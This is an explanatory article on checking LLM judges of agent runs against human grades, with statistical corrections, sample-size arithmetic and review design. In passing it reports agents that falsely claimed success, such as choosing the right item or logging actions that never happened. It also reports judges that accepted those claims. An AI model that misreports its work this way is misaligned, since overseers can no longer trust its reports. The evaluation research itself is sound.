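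Lù and colleagues found a case of this with web agents. On one benchmark, experts passed 42.3% of the runs by an agent built on GPT-4o and 33.3% of those by an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL. A judge built on GPT-4o passed 50.0% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 52.6% of the Qwen agent's. It overestimated both agents' success rates, but the Qwen agent's by so much more that it ranked that agent higher.

### Lenient judges

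Many of the judges tested so far pass too much bad work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they also passed more than 75% of the invalid feedback.

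Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that recognized 96% of the valid items and 25% of the invalid ones would be right 91% of the time. Approving everything would score 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognized only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its accuracy was about 82%. A developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it despite its lead in catching invalid feedback. Kappa would not have helped much either, because it is roughly 0.2 for both judges.

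A majority vote of the 14 models caught even less of the invalid feedback, 19.2%. Rejecting an item whenever at least four models marked it invalid raised this to 30.9%. These models are now old, and commenting on a student's program is very different from issuing refunds, so the exact rates won't carry over, but the same arithmetic will apply wherever bad work is rare.

The twelve judges of web agents that Lù and colleagues tested had a milder form of the problem. None exceeded 70% precision, the share of runs passed by the judge that experts also passed. The most precise judge passed 83.1% of the good runs, but about 30% of the runs it passed were bad. A second expert regraded one agent's runs on one of the benchmarks and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time, so unclear tasks probably explain only part of the judges' disagreement with experts.

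Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. If experts had passed 30% of the runs, the most precise judge's figures would imply a false pass rate of only about 15%. The refund judge passes 40% of bad runs, yet its precision is higher, at 133 / 157 or 85%, because the agent it judges usually succeeds.

In Lù and colleagues' study, the judges often made mistakes because they trusted the agent. One agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the correct one, and the judge passed the run. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal and never completed the purchase, but the judge wrote in its explanation that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" it.

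### Stricter judges and better evidence

A newer judge, built to check the agent's statements against the evidence, made the opposite mistake more often. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the Universal Verifier, which writes a rubric from the task before looking at the run, finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, and searches separately for side effects. They compared it with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 runs graded by in-house experts and 106 graded by outside annotators.

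| Judge and model | Kappa (140 / 106 runs) | True pass rate | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 76% / 88% | 45% / 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 56% / 82% | 10% / 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 67% / 88% | 22% / 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 43% / 71% | 7% / 26% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 68% / 69% | 1% / 8% |

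With a stronger model, the earlier judges passed far fewer bad runs but also failed more good ones. The Universal Verifier almost never passed bad runs, but it failed nearly a third of the good ones. A developer who needs to avoid rewarding bad runs would accept that, but one who wants to know how often the agent succeeds would get too low a figure.

The 106 runs are the better test because Rosset and colleagues used the other 140 repeatedly while developing the verifier, so its results on those may be inflated. But the published rates imply that people passed only about 18 of the 106 runs, so the true pass rates for that set are very rough. Rosset and colleagues also conclude that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, since its kappa of 0.58 is close to the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57. This claim is somewhat generous, because the 0.58 comes from comparing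 the verifier with a pooled human verdict.

In a separate comparison, the outside annotators graded each run before and after they saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Their agreement with the verifier, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63. They changed about a sixth of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Many of these changes were probably corrections, because the verifier had pointed to a failure that the annotator had missed. Others may have been deference, and the data don't show which were which. Reporting only the higher figure would overstate how often people reach the verifier's verdict on their own.

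A judge can also be too strict because it lacks evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (the 2025 experiment by Zhuge and colleagues, not the later survey of the same name) compared a plain judge with one that could search and read an agent's files. Three coding agents attempted 55 tasks with 365 requirements in all. Three experts graded every requirement, disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of them, and then debated until they agreed. This took 86.5 hours.

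| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, by human consensus | 22% | 45% | 43% |
| Requirements met, by plain judge | 19% | 13% | 11% |
| Plain judge's agreement with consensus | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| File-reading judge's agreement with consensus | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Single expert's agreement with consensus, on average | 89% | 85% | 86% |

The plain judge missed most of what GPT-Pilot and OpenHands had achieved. It agreed with the experts much more often on MetaGPT's work, at 84%, but a judge could have scored 78% there by failing every requirement, because MetaGPT met so few. On OpenHands' work, the new judge's agreement with the experts rose from 65% to 90% as the researchers gave it a map of the project and tools for finding and reading files.

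Zhuge and colleagues suggest that the file-reading judge could be more useful than an average single expert. But one of the three experts was much less accurate than the others and pulled the average down. The other two did better than the judge on two of the three agents, though they had an advantage because they had helped to form the consensus.

Even a judge that can see screenshots may miss information that a program reads directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people graded 120 completed runs by agents that use desktop software. The judge matched their verdict on 95 runs, and a hand-written program matched it on 113. The gap was smaller on single checklist items, where the judge matched people 92.2% of the time and the program 97.3%, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole run. The judge often saw only a small part of a terminal window and had to guess the rest.

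### Differences between criteria

An overall figure can also combine criteria on which the judge does well with others on which it does badly. In Singh and colleagues' voice-agent study, which tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges, the human averages were close to the judges' on turn efficiency, which measures whether the agent wasted the customer's time, and on whether the agent asked for confirmation when it needed to. The gap was far larger on safety, where people's scores across the telecom conversations were three to six times as high as either judge's.

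Singh and colleagues trace much of the safety gap to calls that the agent transferred to a human employee, for example because a SIM card was locked. The annotators recognized a transfer as the safe choice, but the judges sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the task, and the rubric was ambiguous on this point. So when people agree with one another but the judge doesn't agree with them, the judge isn't always at fault. The annotators may share an understanding that the rubric leaves out, and the remedy is to add it.

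On other measures, the annotators differed too much to provide a target for the judge. In one set of telecom conversations, they counted the turns an agent needed to recover from a mistake, and their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

The study compares averages over many conversations, so even its good results don't show that the judges were right in individual cases. Its strongest-looking results are correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 between the human and judge averages across ten measures in the retail conversations. Much of that correlation probably arises because one measure counts turns, while the others mostly stay between 0 and 1. When the researchers compared only the order of the measures, the correlations fell to 0.62 and 0.54.

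### Whether agreement with people is enough

All these studies take the human grades as correct. Chehbouni and colleagues object that agreement with people establishes only convergent validity, which means that a measurement matches another measurement of the same thing. They list six further kinds of validity. Four of them raise practical questions for the refund judge:

- **Content validity:** does the rubric cover everything that matters, including side effects?
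- **Discriminant validity:** does the score for clarity measure clarity, or does it mostly rise with politeness?
- **Predictive validity:** do customers complain less about the runs that pass?
- **Consequential validity:** what happens once the shop relies on the scores, for example to decide which refunds staff review?

The other two are face validity (whether the results look plausible) and hypothesis validity (whether they support what researchers already know). A judge could agree with people on every run and still fall short on several of these types of validity. For example, if the rubric omits side effects, both people and the judge may pass the same harmful run.

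The human grades may be wrong as well. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that experts in Lù and colleagues' study had marked as successful, and considered 8 of them failures. But the two teams may have defined success differently, since Rosset and colleagues asked whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, studied three human evaluations, each of which other teams had repeated twice. In each case, one repetition supported the original result and the other contradicted it. Groups of language models agreed strongly with the supporting one. Huidrom and Belz suggest that models could help decide which human result to trust. The models' agreement is weak evidence on its own, because models tend to share mistakes, and one of the comparisons covered only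 three systems. But the study shows how much can depend on a single round of grading, since the same judge would have looked excellent against one repetition and useless against the other.

Omar and colleagues give the main reply to the validity criticism: for many tasks there is no independent truth to check against, so human judgment defines the correct label. This answers the criticism for questions such as whether customers can follow an explanation, provided the right people graded carefully. But measuring agreement can't reveal a criterion that everybody forgot. The shop should measure agreement first, because a judge that doesn't follow people on clarity isn't measuring clarity. It can then check the scores against complaints and look for failures that the rubric doesn't mention.

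### What a report on a judge should state

A reader who sees only "our judge agrees with human experts 84.5% of the time" can't tell whether the judge is fit for use. A useful report would include:

- **The judge:** the exact model version, its instructions and rubric, and the evidence it received.
- **The people:** who they were, how many graded each run, how they settled disagreements, and whether they had seen the judge's verdicts.
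- **The runs:** how many there were, which agents produced them, how the developer chose them, and whether anyone had used them to tune the judge.
- **All four counts from the table:** readers can calculate every other figure from 133, 24, 7 and 36.
- **Missing verdicts:** in Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label, and how researchers handled these gaps changed the results considerably.
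- **The true and false pass rates, with their uncertainty:** for the refund judge, 95% (90 to 98%) and 40% (29 to 53%). If the rubric has several criteria, each needs its own figures.
- **Agreement among people:** measured on the same runs and against the same kind of target as the judge's.
- **The intended use:** a false pass rate of 40% may be tolerable in a judge that helps staff decide what to read first, but not in one that approves refunds.

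## Correcting the judge's scores with a sample of human grades

The refund judge passes 40% of the runs that people fail, so its pass rate makes the agent look better than it is. The shop knows roughly how large this error is, so it can correct for it. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 further runs from the same stream as the 200 in the locked set, and passes 1,600 of them (80%). The shop wants to know what share of such runs people would pass.

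### Two ways to correct a pass rate

The error-rate correction works backwards from the judge's mistakes. Let x be the share of runs that people would pass. The judge passes 95% of those and 40% of the rest, so:

0.95x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.80

x = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 72.7%

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) recommends it for automated judges and points out that a raw score can be too high or too low. The refund judge's score is too high when people pass fewer than about 89% of the agent's runs. Above that, it is too low, because the judge wrongly fails more good runs than it wrongly passes bad ones.

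Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the average gap between people and the judge. In the locked set, people passed 70% of the runs and the judge passed 78.5%, so the shop takes 8.5 points off the judge's new score:

0.80 + (0.70 − 0.785) = 71.5%

### How precise the corrected scores are

Both results depend on which 200 runs people happened to grade. To get a 95% interval, the shop calculates the variance of the estimate, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96. For prediction-powered inference, the variance has two parts:

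variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − g²)/m

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the n new runs, m is the number of runs that people graded, d is the share of those runs on which the judge and people disagreed (31 of 200, or 0.155), and g is the average gap (0.085). The sum is 0.00008 + 0.00074 = 0.00082, which gives a margin of error of ±5.6 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human grades, so having the judge grade a million runs would only reduce the margin to ±5.3 points.

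The formula for the error-rate correction has three parts, because the shop has to estimate the judge's pass rate, its false pass rate f and its true pass rate t:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² × f(1 − f)/60 + x² × t(1 − t)/140] / (t − f)²

With the refund figures, the variance is (0.00008 + 0.00030 + 0.00018) / 0.55² = 0.00184, which gives a margin of ±8.4 points. The shop could also ignore the judge and report that human graders passed 70% of 200 runs. The variance would then be 0.70 × 0.30 / 200 = 0.00105, for a margin of ±6.4 points.

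| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Human grades that would be as precise on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human grades alone | 70.0% | ±6.4 | 200 |
| Error-rate correction | 72.7% | ±8.4 | 114 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71.5% | ±5.6 | 256 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 70.9% | ±5.2 | 304 |

With ordinary prediction-powered inference, the judge's 2,000 verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 56 extra human grades would. At five minutes a run, one person could produce those grades in under five hours.

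The error-rate correction is less precise than the pass rate estimated from the human grades alone. It uses those grades only to estimate how often the judge errs, and leaves out the direct evidence that people passed 70% of a random sample. Dividing by 0.55 then multiplies the remaining uncertainty by about 1.8. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect.

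The tuned version in the last row is the best of these methods when the human-graded runs are a random sample. In the locked set, people passed 133 of the 157 runs that the judge passed (84.7%) and 7 of the 43 that it failed (16.3%). The shop applies these two percentages to all 2,200 runs, of which the judge passed 1,757 and failed 443:

(1,757 × 0.847 + 443 × 0.163) / 2,200 = 70.9%

Chen and colleagues show that for pass-or-fail verdicts and large samples, this calculation is equivalent to weighting the judge's evidence according to how closely its verdicts follow human grades. A useless judge would get a weight of zero, so the shop would rely only on its human grades.

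The raw score, by contrast, has an interval of only ±1.8 points with 2,000 verdicts, but that interval reflects uncertainty about how much work the judge would pass, not how much people would pass. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that correctly recognized 90% of good work and 70% of bad work. Intervals around its raw score almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few pass rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly canceled out. Intervals around the corrected score contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended.

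### When a correction goes wrong

However, the error-rate correction has the important advantage of working when the share of good runs changes. The table shows the average estimate each method would give in three situations, using 200 human grades.

| Situation | Truth | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered | Tuned | Human grades alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has improved since people graded, and the judge's error rates are the same | 90% | 90% | 81% | 77% | 70% |
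| The judge now passes 60% of bad runs instead of 40% | 70% | 81% | 76% | 74% | 70% |
| People graded 100 runs that the judge passed and 100 that it failed | 70% | 92% | 79% | 68% | 50% |

In the first situation, prediction-powered inference fails because the average gap between the judge's score and the human score depends on the share of bad runs. When human graders fail 30% of runs, the judge's score is 8.5 points too high. When they fail 10%, it is half a point too low, so subtracting 8.5 points leaves it 9 points too low. The error-rate correction allows the mix of good and bad runs to change, provided the judge's error rate on each kind stays the same. Lee and colleagues compared this correction with four alternatives, including ordinary prediction-powered inference, and found that only it remained unbiased under this kind of change.

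The second situation could arise if a new version of the agent writes more convincing confirmation messages. The judge's pass rate rises by six percentage points, although people would not pass more runs, and dividing by 0.55 turns this into an error of 11 points. The human grades alone give the right answer here only because the share of good runs happens to be the same.

In the last situation, the human-graded runs include far too many that the judge failed, so the judge seems to pass only 15% of bad runs instead of 40%. The shop can correct this because it knows how it chose the runs. If it weights the graded runs so that each kind has the same share as in the full stream, every method works again. But if staff graded whichever runs led to complaints, nobody knows how likely each run was to be chosen, so no formula can correct for the selection.

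Choosing runs by the human verdict is less harmful. The error-rate correction measures good and bad runs separately, so the shop can use any proportion of each. Lee and colleagues give a rule for choosing the proportion, based on a small trial. Under that rule, the shop would use 83 bad runs and 117 good ones for the refund judge, but this would only narrow the interval from ±8.4 to about ±8.0. The shop also can't tell which runs people will fail until people have graded them.

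Comparing two agents is riskier than scoring one, because a judge may be more accurate on one agent's work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones, and the results were very misleading:

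- The raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind.
- The error-rate correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind.
- The error-rate correction with separate rates put it about level, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.
- Prediction-powered inference, with separate grades for each model, put it 14.9 points ahead. This is the right direction, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true difference.

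Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the judge's true and false pass rates for each agent. For the refund judge, this difference is 0.55. In the biology test, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, a clear sign that the two shouldn't be corrected with the same rates. Shared rates can also mislead when there is no clear sign. On math questions, the two models were practically tied, and the difference in the judge's accuracy between them could have been chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. When the judge is weak or its accuracy differs between agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favorable result.

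The judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of run by the same agent. The refund judge might easily recognize a wrong amount but overlook a missing agreement. As long as people grade a random sample and the mix of runs stays the same, these differences average out. If customers start returning more damaged goods, the old averages no longer apply. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each kind of run separately and combining the results, but this takes more human grades. If the 60 failed runs in the locked set were spread evenly over four kinds of refund, each false pass rate would be estimated from 15 runs, and an estimate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

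### How much human grading a judge can replace

A developer might hope that a good enough correction would turn a large number of cheap verdicts into a precise score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that there is a ceiling. However many runs the judge grades, the human grades can be worth at most this many times their number:

1 / (1 − r²)

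Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the refund judge r is 0.61, so the ceiling is 1.6. Adding its verdicts to 200 human grades can therefore give an estimate no more precise than about 320 human grades would give alone. This limit applies to every method that is unbiased (right on average) and uses only the verdicts themselves, and the tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches it.

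Dorner and colleagues then considered judges that are no better than the system they grade. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the agent succeeds, the ceiling is at most two. For example, if people would pass 90% of an agent's runs and the judge disagrees with people on 10%, the judge's mistakes are as common as the agent's failures, so measuring the mistakes takes about as much human work as measuring the failures. This matters most for the newest agents, since there may be no stronger model to judge them.

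The refund judge is better than this, because it errs on 15.5% of runs while the agent fails 30%. A more general version of the theorem would allow a ceiling of almost four, but the actual ceiling is 1.6, which shows that the theorem gives a best case. High agreement doesn't guarantee large savings either. If people passed 90% of the agent's runs, the judge would agree with them more often, but the ceiling would fall to 1.4.

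In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues found ceilings above two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting a judge state a probability instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat. The limit of two doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the work. A judge that can look up a refund in the database may be far more accurate than the agent that handled the conversation, and could then save much more human grading.

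Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used only 10% of the votes, between 41 and 49 for each pair of chatbots. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the error-rate correction. But by a rough calculation, the human votes alone would have given intervals 23 to 26 points wide, so adding the judges doesn't seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed. In theory the tuned method does at least as well as human votes alone, but it probably had too few votes here to estimate the right weight for the judge.

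Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *The RAT*, with far more verdicts. They evaluated a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, adding 5,000 answers graded by GPT-4o mini to 200 labeled by humans. The 95% interval for the share of correct answers shrank only from 12.5 to 11.5 points, about as much as it would have with 35 more human labels. The estimate's average error hardly changed. The judge passed 88% of the right answers and 43% of the wrong ones, slightly worse than the refund judge. A newer judge with a lower false pass rate would have helped more.

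The error-rate correction needs an even better judge before it saves any human grading. Suppose a judge is equally accurate on good and bad runs and has graded an unlimited number of them. If people pass half the runs, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that the judge must be right about 85% of the time for its corrected score to be more precise than the human grades alone. If people pass 90%, it must be right about 93% of the time. None of the judges Lee and colleagues tested on chatbot comparisons met this standard, though stronger models came closer.

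In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to save more human grading by accepting a small bias. Their method searches for the combination of pass rate and judge error rates that best fits all the data, but limits the error rates to a plausible range. The human grades determine this range, which narrows as people add more. For the refund judge, it would allow a false pass rate between about 33% and 47%. The limits prevent a few unlucky grades from producing an absurd result, but if the true error rate lies outside them, the estimate will be wrong on average. Because the method is biased, Dorner and colleagues' ceiling does not apply to it.

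Shen and colleagues report modest gains, with a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than other methods gave. Collecting a tenth more human grades would bring roughly the same reduction. Sorting the runs by the judge's confidence and setting separate limits for each group raised the reduction to about 30%. The improvement was largest when there were few human grades. With the shop's 200 human grades, the best-fitting error rates already lie inside the limits, so the basic method would give the same 70.9% as tuned prediction-powered inference.

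### Why a panel of judges needs more human grades

A panel of judges might agree with human graders more closely than a single judge does, but assembling one takes human grades, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Comparing more panels takes more grades, because with only a few graded runs, one panel will probably look good by luck. Correcting the chosen panel's score then takes a separate set of grades that weren't used to choose it.

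Suppose the shop has only 200 human grades and uses half of them to build a panel. With the other 100, prediction-powered inference would give ±7.7 points for the original judge, compared with ±5.6 if all 200 went to the correction. To get back to ±5.6, the panel would have to disagree with people about half as often as the single judge does. That is a lot to expect, given that Kohli's panel mostly did worse than its best member.

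Flexible rules for combining votes need the most grades. If the shop used 100 grades to fit a separate value for each of the 128 possible voting patterns of seven judges, it would have less than one grade per pattern on average. Such a rule can help if the combination of votes contains information that the individual votes do not. In artificial data that Zhu and colleagues built to have this property, the rule's mean squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the human grades covered all the patterns. Unless a shop has evidence that its judges' votes have this property, it will usually do better with a simple average or a single judge.

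### Choosing the number of human grades

The shop can work out how many human grades it needs before paying for them:

1. Decide how precise the score must be for the decision at hand. If the shop will release the agent only when people would pass at least 65% of its runs, and expects about 70%, it needs an interval of ±5 points or less.
2. Have people grade 50 to 100 random runs, and count how often the judge disagrees with them and in which direction.
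3. Put those figures into the variance formula and solve for m, the number of human grades.

For prediction-powered inference with a wanted precision of ±h, the formula becomes:

m = (d − g²) / [(h/1.96)² − p(1 − p)/n]

With the refund judge's figures and h = 0.05, this is 0.148 / (0.00065 − 0.00008), or about 260. The table gives the approximate number for each method when the judge has graded 2,000 runs.

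| Precision wanted | Human grades alone | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 80 | 135 | 60 | 50 |
| ±5 points | 320 | 820 | 260 | 210 |
| ±3 points | 900 | Out of reach | 960 | 640 |

The 2,000 judge verdicts are too few for a precision of ±3 points. They add enough uncertainty that ordinary prediction-powered inference needs more human grades than using human grades alone would, and the error-rate correction can't reach this precision. If the judge graded 20,000 runs, ordinary prediction-powered inference would need about 650 human grades instead of 960.

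Comparing two versions of the agent takes many more human grades. To measure the difference to within four points, the shop would need about 730 human grades for each version, even with the tuned method. Testing both versions on the same customer requests can reduce this number, because a request that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The shop also needs enough grades for each kind of run it wants to report separately. It needs new grades when a change to the agent or the judge makes the old correction out of date.

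The first 50 to 100 grades give only a rough idea of how often the judge errs, so the shop should repeat the calculation as more grades come in. It should stop collecting grades when the interval is narrow enough for the decision. If it instead stops when the pass rate looks good, it will tend to stop after a lucky batch and report too high a score.

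## Building human review into a running pipeline

Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 runs a month. A careful review takes ten minutes because the reviewer checks every criterion, consults the shop's database and writes down a reason. Reviewing every run would take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. Reviewing 200 would take about 33 hours, which a small shop can manage, but it has to decide which runs to review and when.

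### Where people can stand

**Before the agent runs**, people can write the criteria. They may take an hour to agree on a rule such as "check the customer's identity before paying", but it then applies to all 2,000 runs. The rule catches only the faults they thought of, and writing it doesn't show whether the judge follows it.

**Grading a random sample** is the only one of these checks that shows how often the judge is wrong overall, because it includes runs that looked ordinary. But it can easily miss rare faults, such as a refund to the wrong card.

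**Reviewing the judge's doubtful cases** finds faults faster. The shop can run the judge twice on each transcript and send people the ones where the verdicts differ. These often reveal unclear lines in the rubric. But this method misses transcripts that the judge gets wrong both times, as when it accepts an agent's false claim to have bought a box of cereal. Using several judges doesn't remove this problem, because models often make the same mistakes.

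**Reading transcripts before a release** can reveal that a score rose or fell for the wrong reason. The reviewer may notice a broken test, a loophole or a strange new habit that no criterion mentions, but she can't tell from a few dozen transcripts how common the problem is.

**Complaints** arrive after the damage is done, but they contain information the transcript lacks, such as a return label that the post office refused. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, leans toward severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. Customers also don't complain about errors in their favor, such as a refund that the policy didn't allow.

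### One month of refunds

The shop could divide its 200 reviews like this:

| How the shop picks the runs | Runs | Hours | People pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 2,000 | 120 | 20 | 84 (70%) |
| At random from the 200 runs on which the judge's two verdicts differed | 60 | 10 | 24 (40%) |
| Every run that led to a complaint | 20 | 3.3 | 8 (40%) |

The shop uses the 120 random runs to estimate how well the agent and the judge are doing, and the other 80 to find faults. If it averaged all 200, it would report a pass rate of 58% instead of 70%, only because staff chose the 80 for looking suspicious. The combined figure would also fall whenever staff got better at spotting suspicious runs, even if the agent hadn't changed.

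A weighted average avoids this. The doubtful runs make up 10% of the month, so they should count for 10% of the estimate. Of the 120 random runs, suppose 12 were doubtful and people passed 5 of them, while they passed 79 of the other 108. Then:

doubtful runs: (5 + 24) / (12 + 60) = 40%

other runs: 79 / 108 = 73%

estimate: 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 73% ≈ 70%

The complaints could also get a weight, but they represent only themselves, 1% of the month, and would hardly move the result.

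Weighting keeps the targeted grades from biasing the estimate, but they add little precision. The extra 60 grades reduce the margin of error from about 8.2 points to 7.6, while 60 grades drawn at random from the whole month would have reduced it to 6.7. The shop can narrow all these margins further by using the judge's verdicts in the correction formulas. So the reason to read doubtful runs is to learn what goes wrong.

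Once reviewers have found a fault, a program can often count the runs that have it. Suppose two complaints mention a return label that the agent sent as a picture without text. The shop can search all 2,000 runs for such messages, which gives a far better measure of how common the fault is than the complaints or the random sample.

The split between the two parts depends on what the shop needs. A shop that is about to base a release on the pass rate needs more random runs, and one that has just changed its returns policy has more reason to look for faults. Either shop should record the two parts separately and keep any grades meant for a future locked test set away from whoever tunes the judge.

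### Human-on-the-Bridge

A more radical way to save the 333 hours is to move nearly all human work to the start. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, June 2026) proposes that experts write the evaluation and software runs it as often as needed. The experts supply background on the field, scenarios designed to make the agent fail, and "juror personas", which are instructions for judges that each assess a run from one angle, such as privacy. They also write the scoring guidelines, rules for what evidence a score requires, and a plan for technical failures. A language model then plays both a difficult user and the jurors.

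The human on the bridge writes the rules in advance. In the two older roles, a human in the loop acts on each case, and a human on the loop watches the automated process and intervenes when necessary.

Bousetouane's argument is mainly about cost, and gives the number of runs after which the method pays for itself:

break-even runs = cost of writing the rules / (cost of human review per run − computing cost per run − share flagged × cost of reviewing a flagged run)

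The last term accounts for the cases that people still review. If writing the rules takes 60 hours, each review takes ten minutes, and the software flags a tenth of the runs for review, the method saves time overall after 3,600 / (10 − 1) = 400 runs, ignoring computing costs.

However, the formula compares the method with reviewing every run, which the shop would not do anyway. If the shop reviews only a tenth of its runs, it spends an average of one minute per run, the same time that reviewing the flagged cases would take. The method then saves no time, and it is worth its 60 hours only if the scenarios find faults that a sample would miss.

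Bousetouane tested agents for coding, financial advice and medical triage in 47 combinations of field, agent and evaluating model. Each combination had ten conversations of 50 turns, for 23,500 turns in all. A program can verify some of the faults without a human grade. In one test, a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 used phrases such as "I've logged" on 8 of 50 turns although the record contained no matching tool call.

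In another test, a financial agent was supposed to log the conversation after any substantive financial discussion. Bousetouane counts 40 turns with such discussion and only 10 logs, and treats the omission as equally objective. But someone has to decide which turns were substantive and whether one log can cover several turns. These questions tend to come up when a person reads the run.

The jurors' scores are much weaker evidence. The median was 7.76 out of 10 with the smallest evaluating model and 6.27 with the largest. Bousetouane infers that larger models are stricter, which is plausible, though the models didn't all assess the same agents. Without human grades, we can't tell which model was closer to experts' judgment. Bousetouane acknowledges this, and also that the study had no comparison without the expert-written material, so it doesn't show how much the experts contributed. He also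 develops the software, through ProofAgent.ai.

The more basic objection is that the experts never see how their rules are applied. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, developers changed their criteria because they were reading outputs. An expert who only writes the rules doesn't get that chance. Suppose the refund rubric says that the customer must accept the correct amount, and a new version of the agent starts offering store credit. The judge may count "sure, $54.04 is fine" as acceptance even if the customer expected the money back on her card, and if the software doesn't flag the run, nobody finds out.

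*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), an earlier account, has experts validate sensitive cases as well as write the rules. That helps, but runs that look ordinary still go unread. Dietz's lists of facts also involve people at the start but, importantly, the expert reads outputs while writing the list. A team can get most of the benefit of Human-on-the-Bridge by having its experts write scenarios and rules, then grade a random sample of runs to check how well the rules work.

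### Anthropic's account of its own practice

Anthropic's January 2026 guide to agent evaluations describes much more reading than Human-on-the-Bridge would involve. As a rule, the company does not take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts. It has built tools for viewing transcripts and says its staff read transcripts regularly. It advises other teams to sort through user feedback constantly, read a sample of transcripts every week, and reserve structured studies with trained raters for calibrating automated judges or for work where human consensus is the standard.

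The reader mainly checks whether each failure seems fair. The guide gives an example from METR, which found that the instructions for several tasks in one of its benchmarks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

Reading transcripts can also show that a good result is overstated. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, was about to report a large improvement in a newer model. He read the transcripts first and found that the model had started adding limits to its database queries. The habit was reasonable, but here it happened to avoid a defect in the testing software. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. A judge that graded only the final answers would probably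 not have revealed the problem, since the answers really were better.

The guide is less definite about how much human review a judge needs. It says occasional review is enough once the system is robust, but recommends frequent calibration against experts for research agents, because what counts as a comprehensive or well-sourced report depends on its purpose. Both can be right for different kinds of work, but it is hard to know when a judge has become robust, and Anthropic doesn't give a threshold. It also doesn't say how many transcripts its staff read or how often reading them changes a score, so the guide is useful as advice but weak evidence of how well the practice works.

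### How human review becomes empty

A team can schedule 200 reviews a month and still learn very little if reviewers see the judge's verdict first and mostly approve it. In this setup, which is common because it looks efficient, the screen shows the transcript, the judge's "pass" and a button to confirm.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of the order. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements from three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, with help from what participants believed was an AI system. The system's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

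One group saw the system's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a judgment of their own with the assessment off the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, and only then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed it. In the case where the system was wrong, the share of people who got it right was:

| | Saw the system's assessment first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
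| Own judgment | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Decision with the assessment on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |

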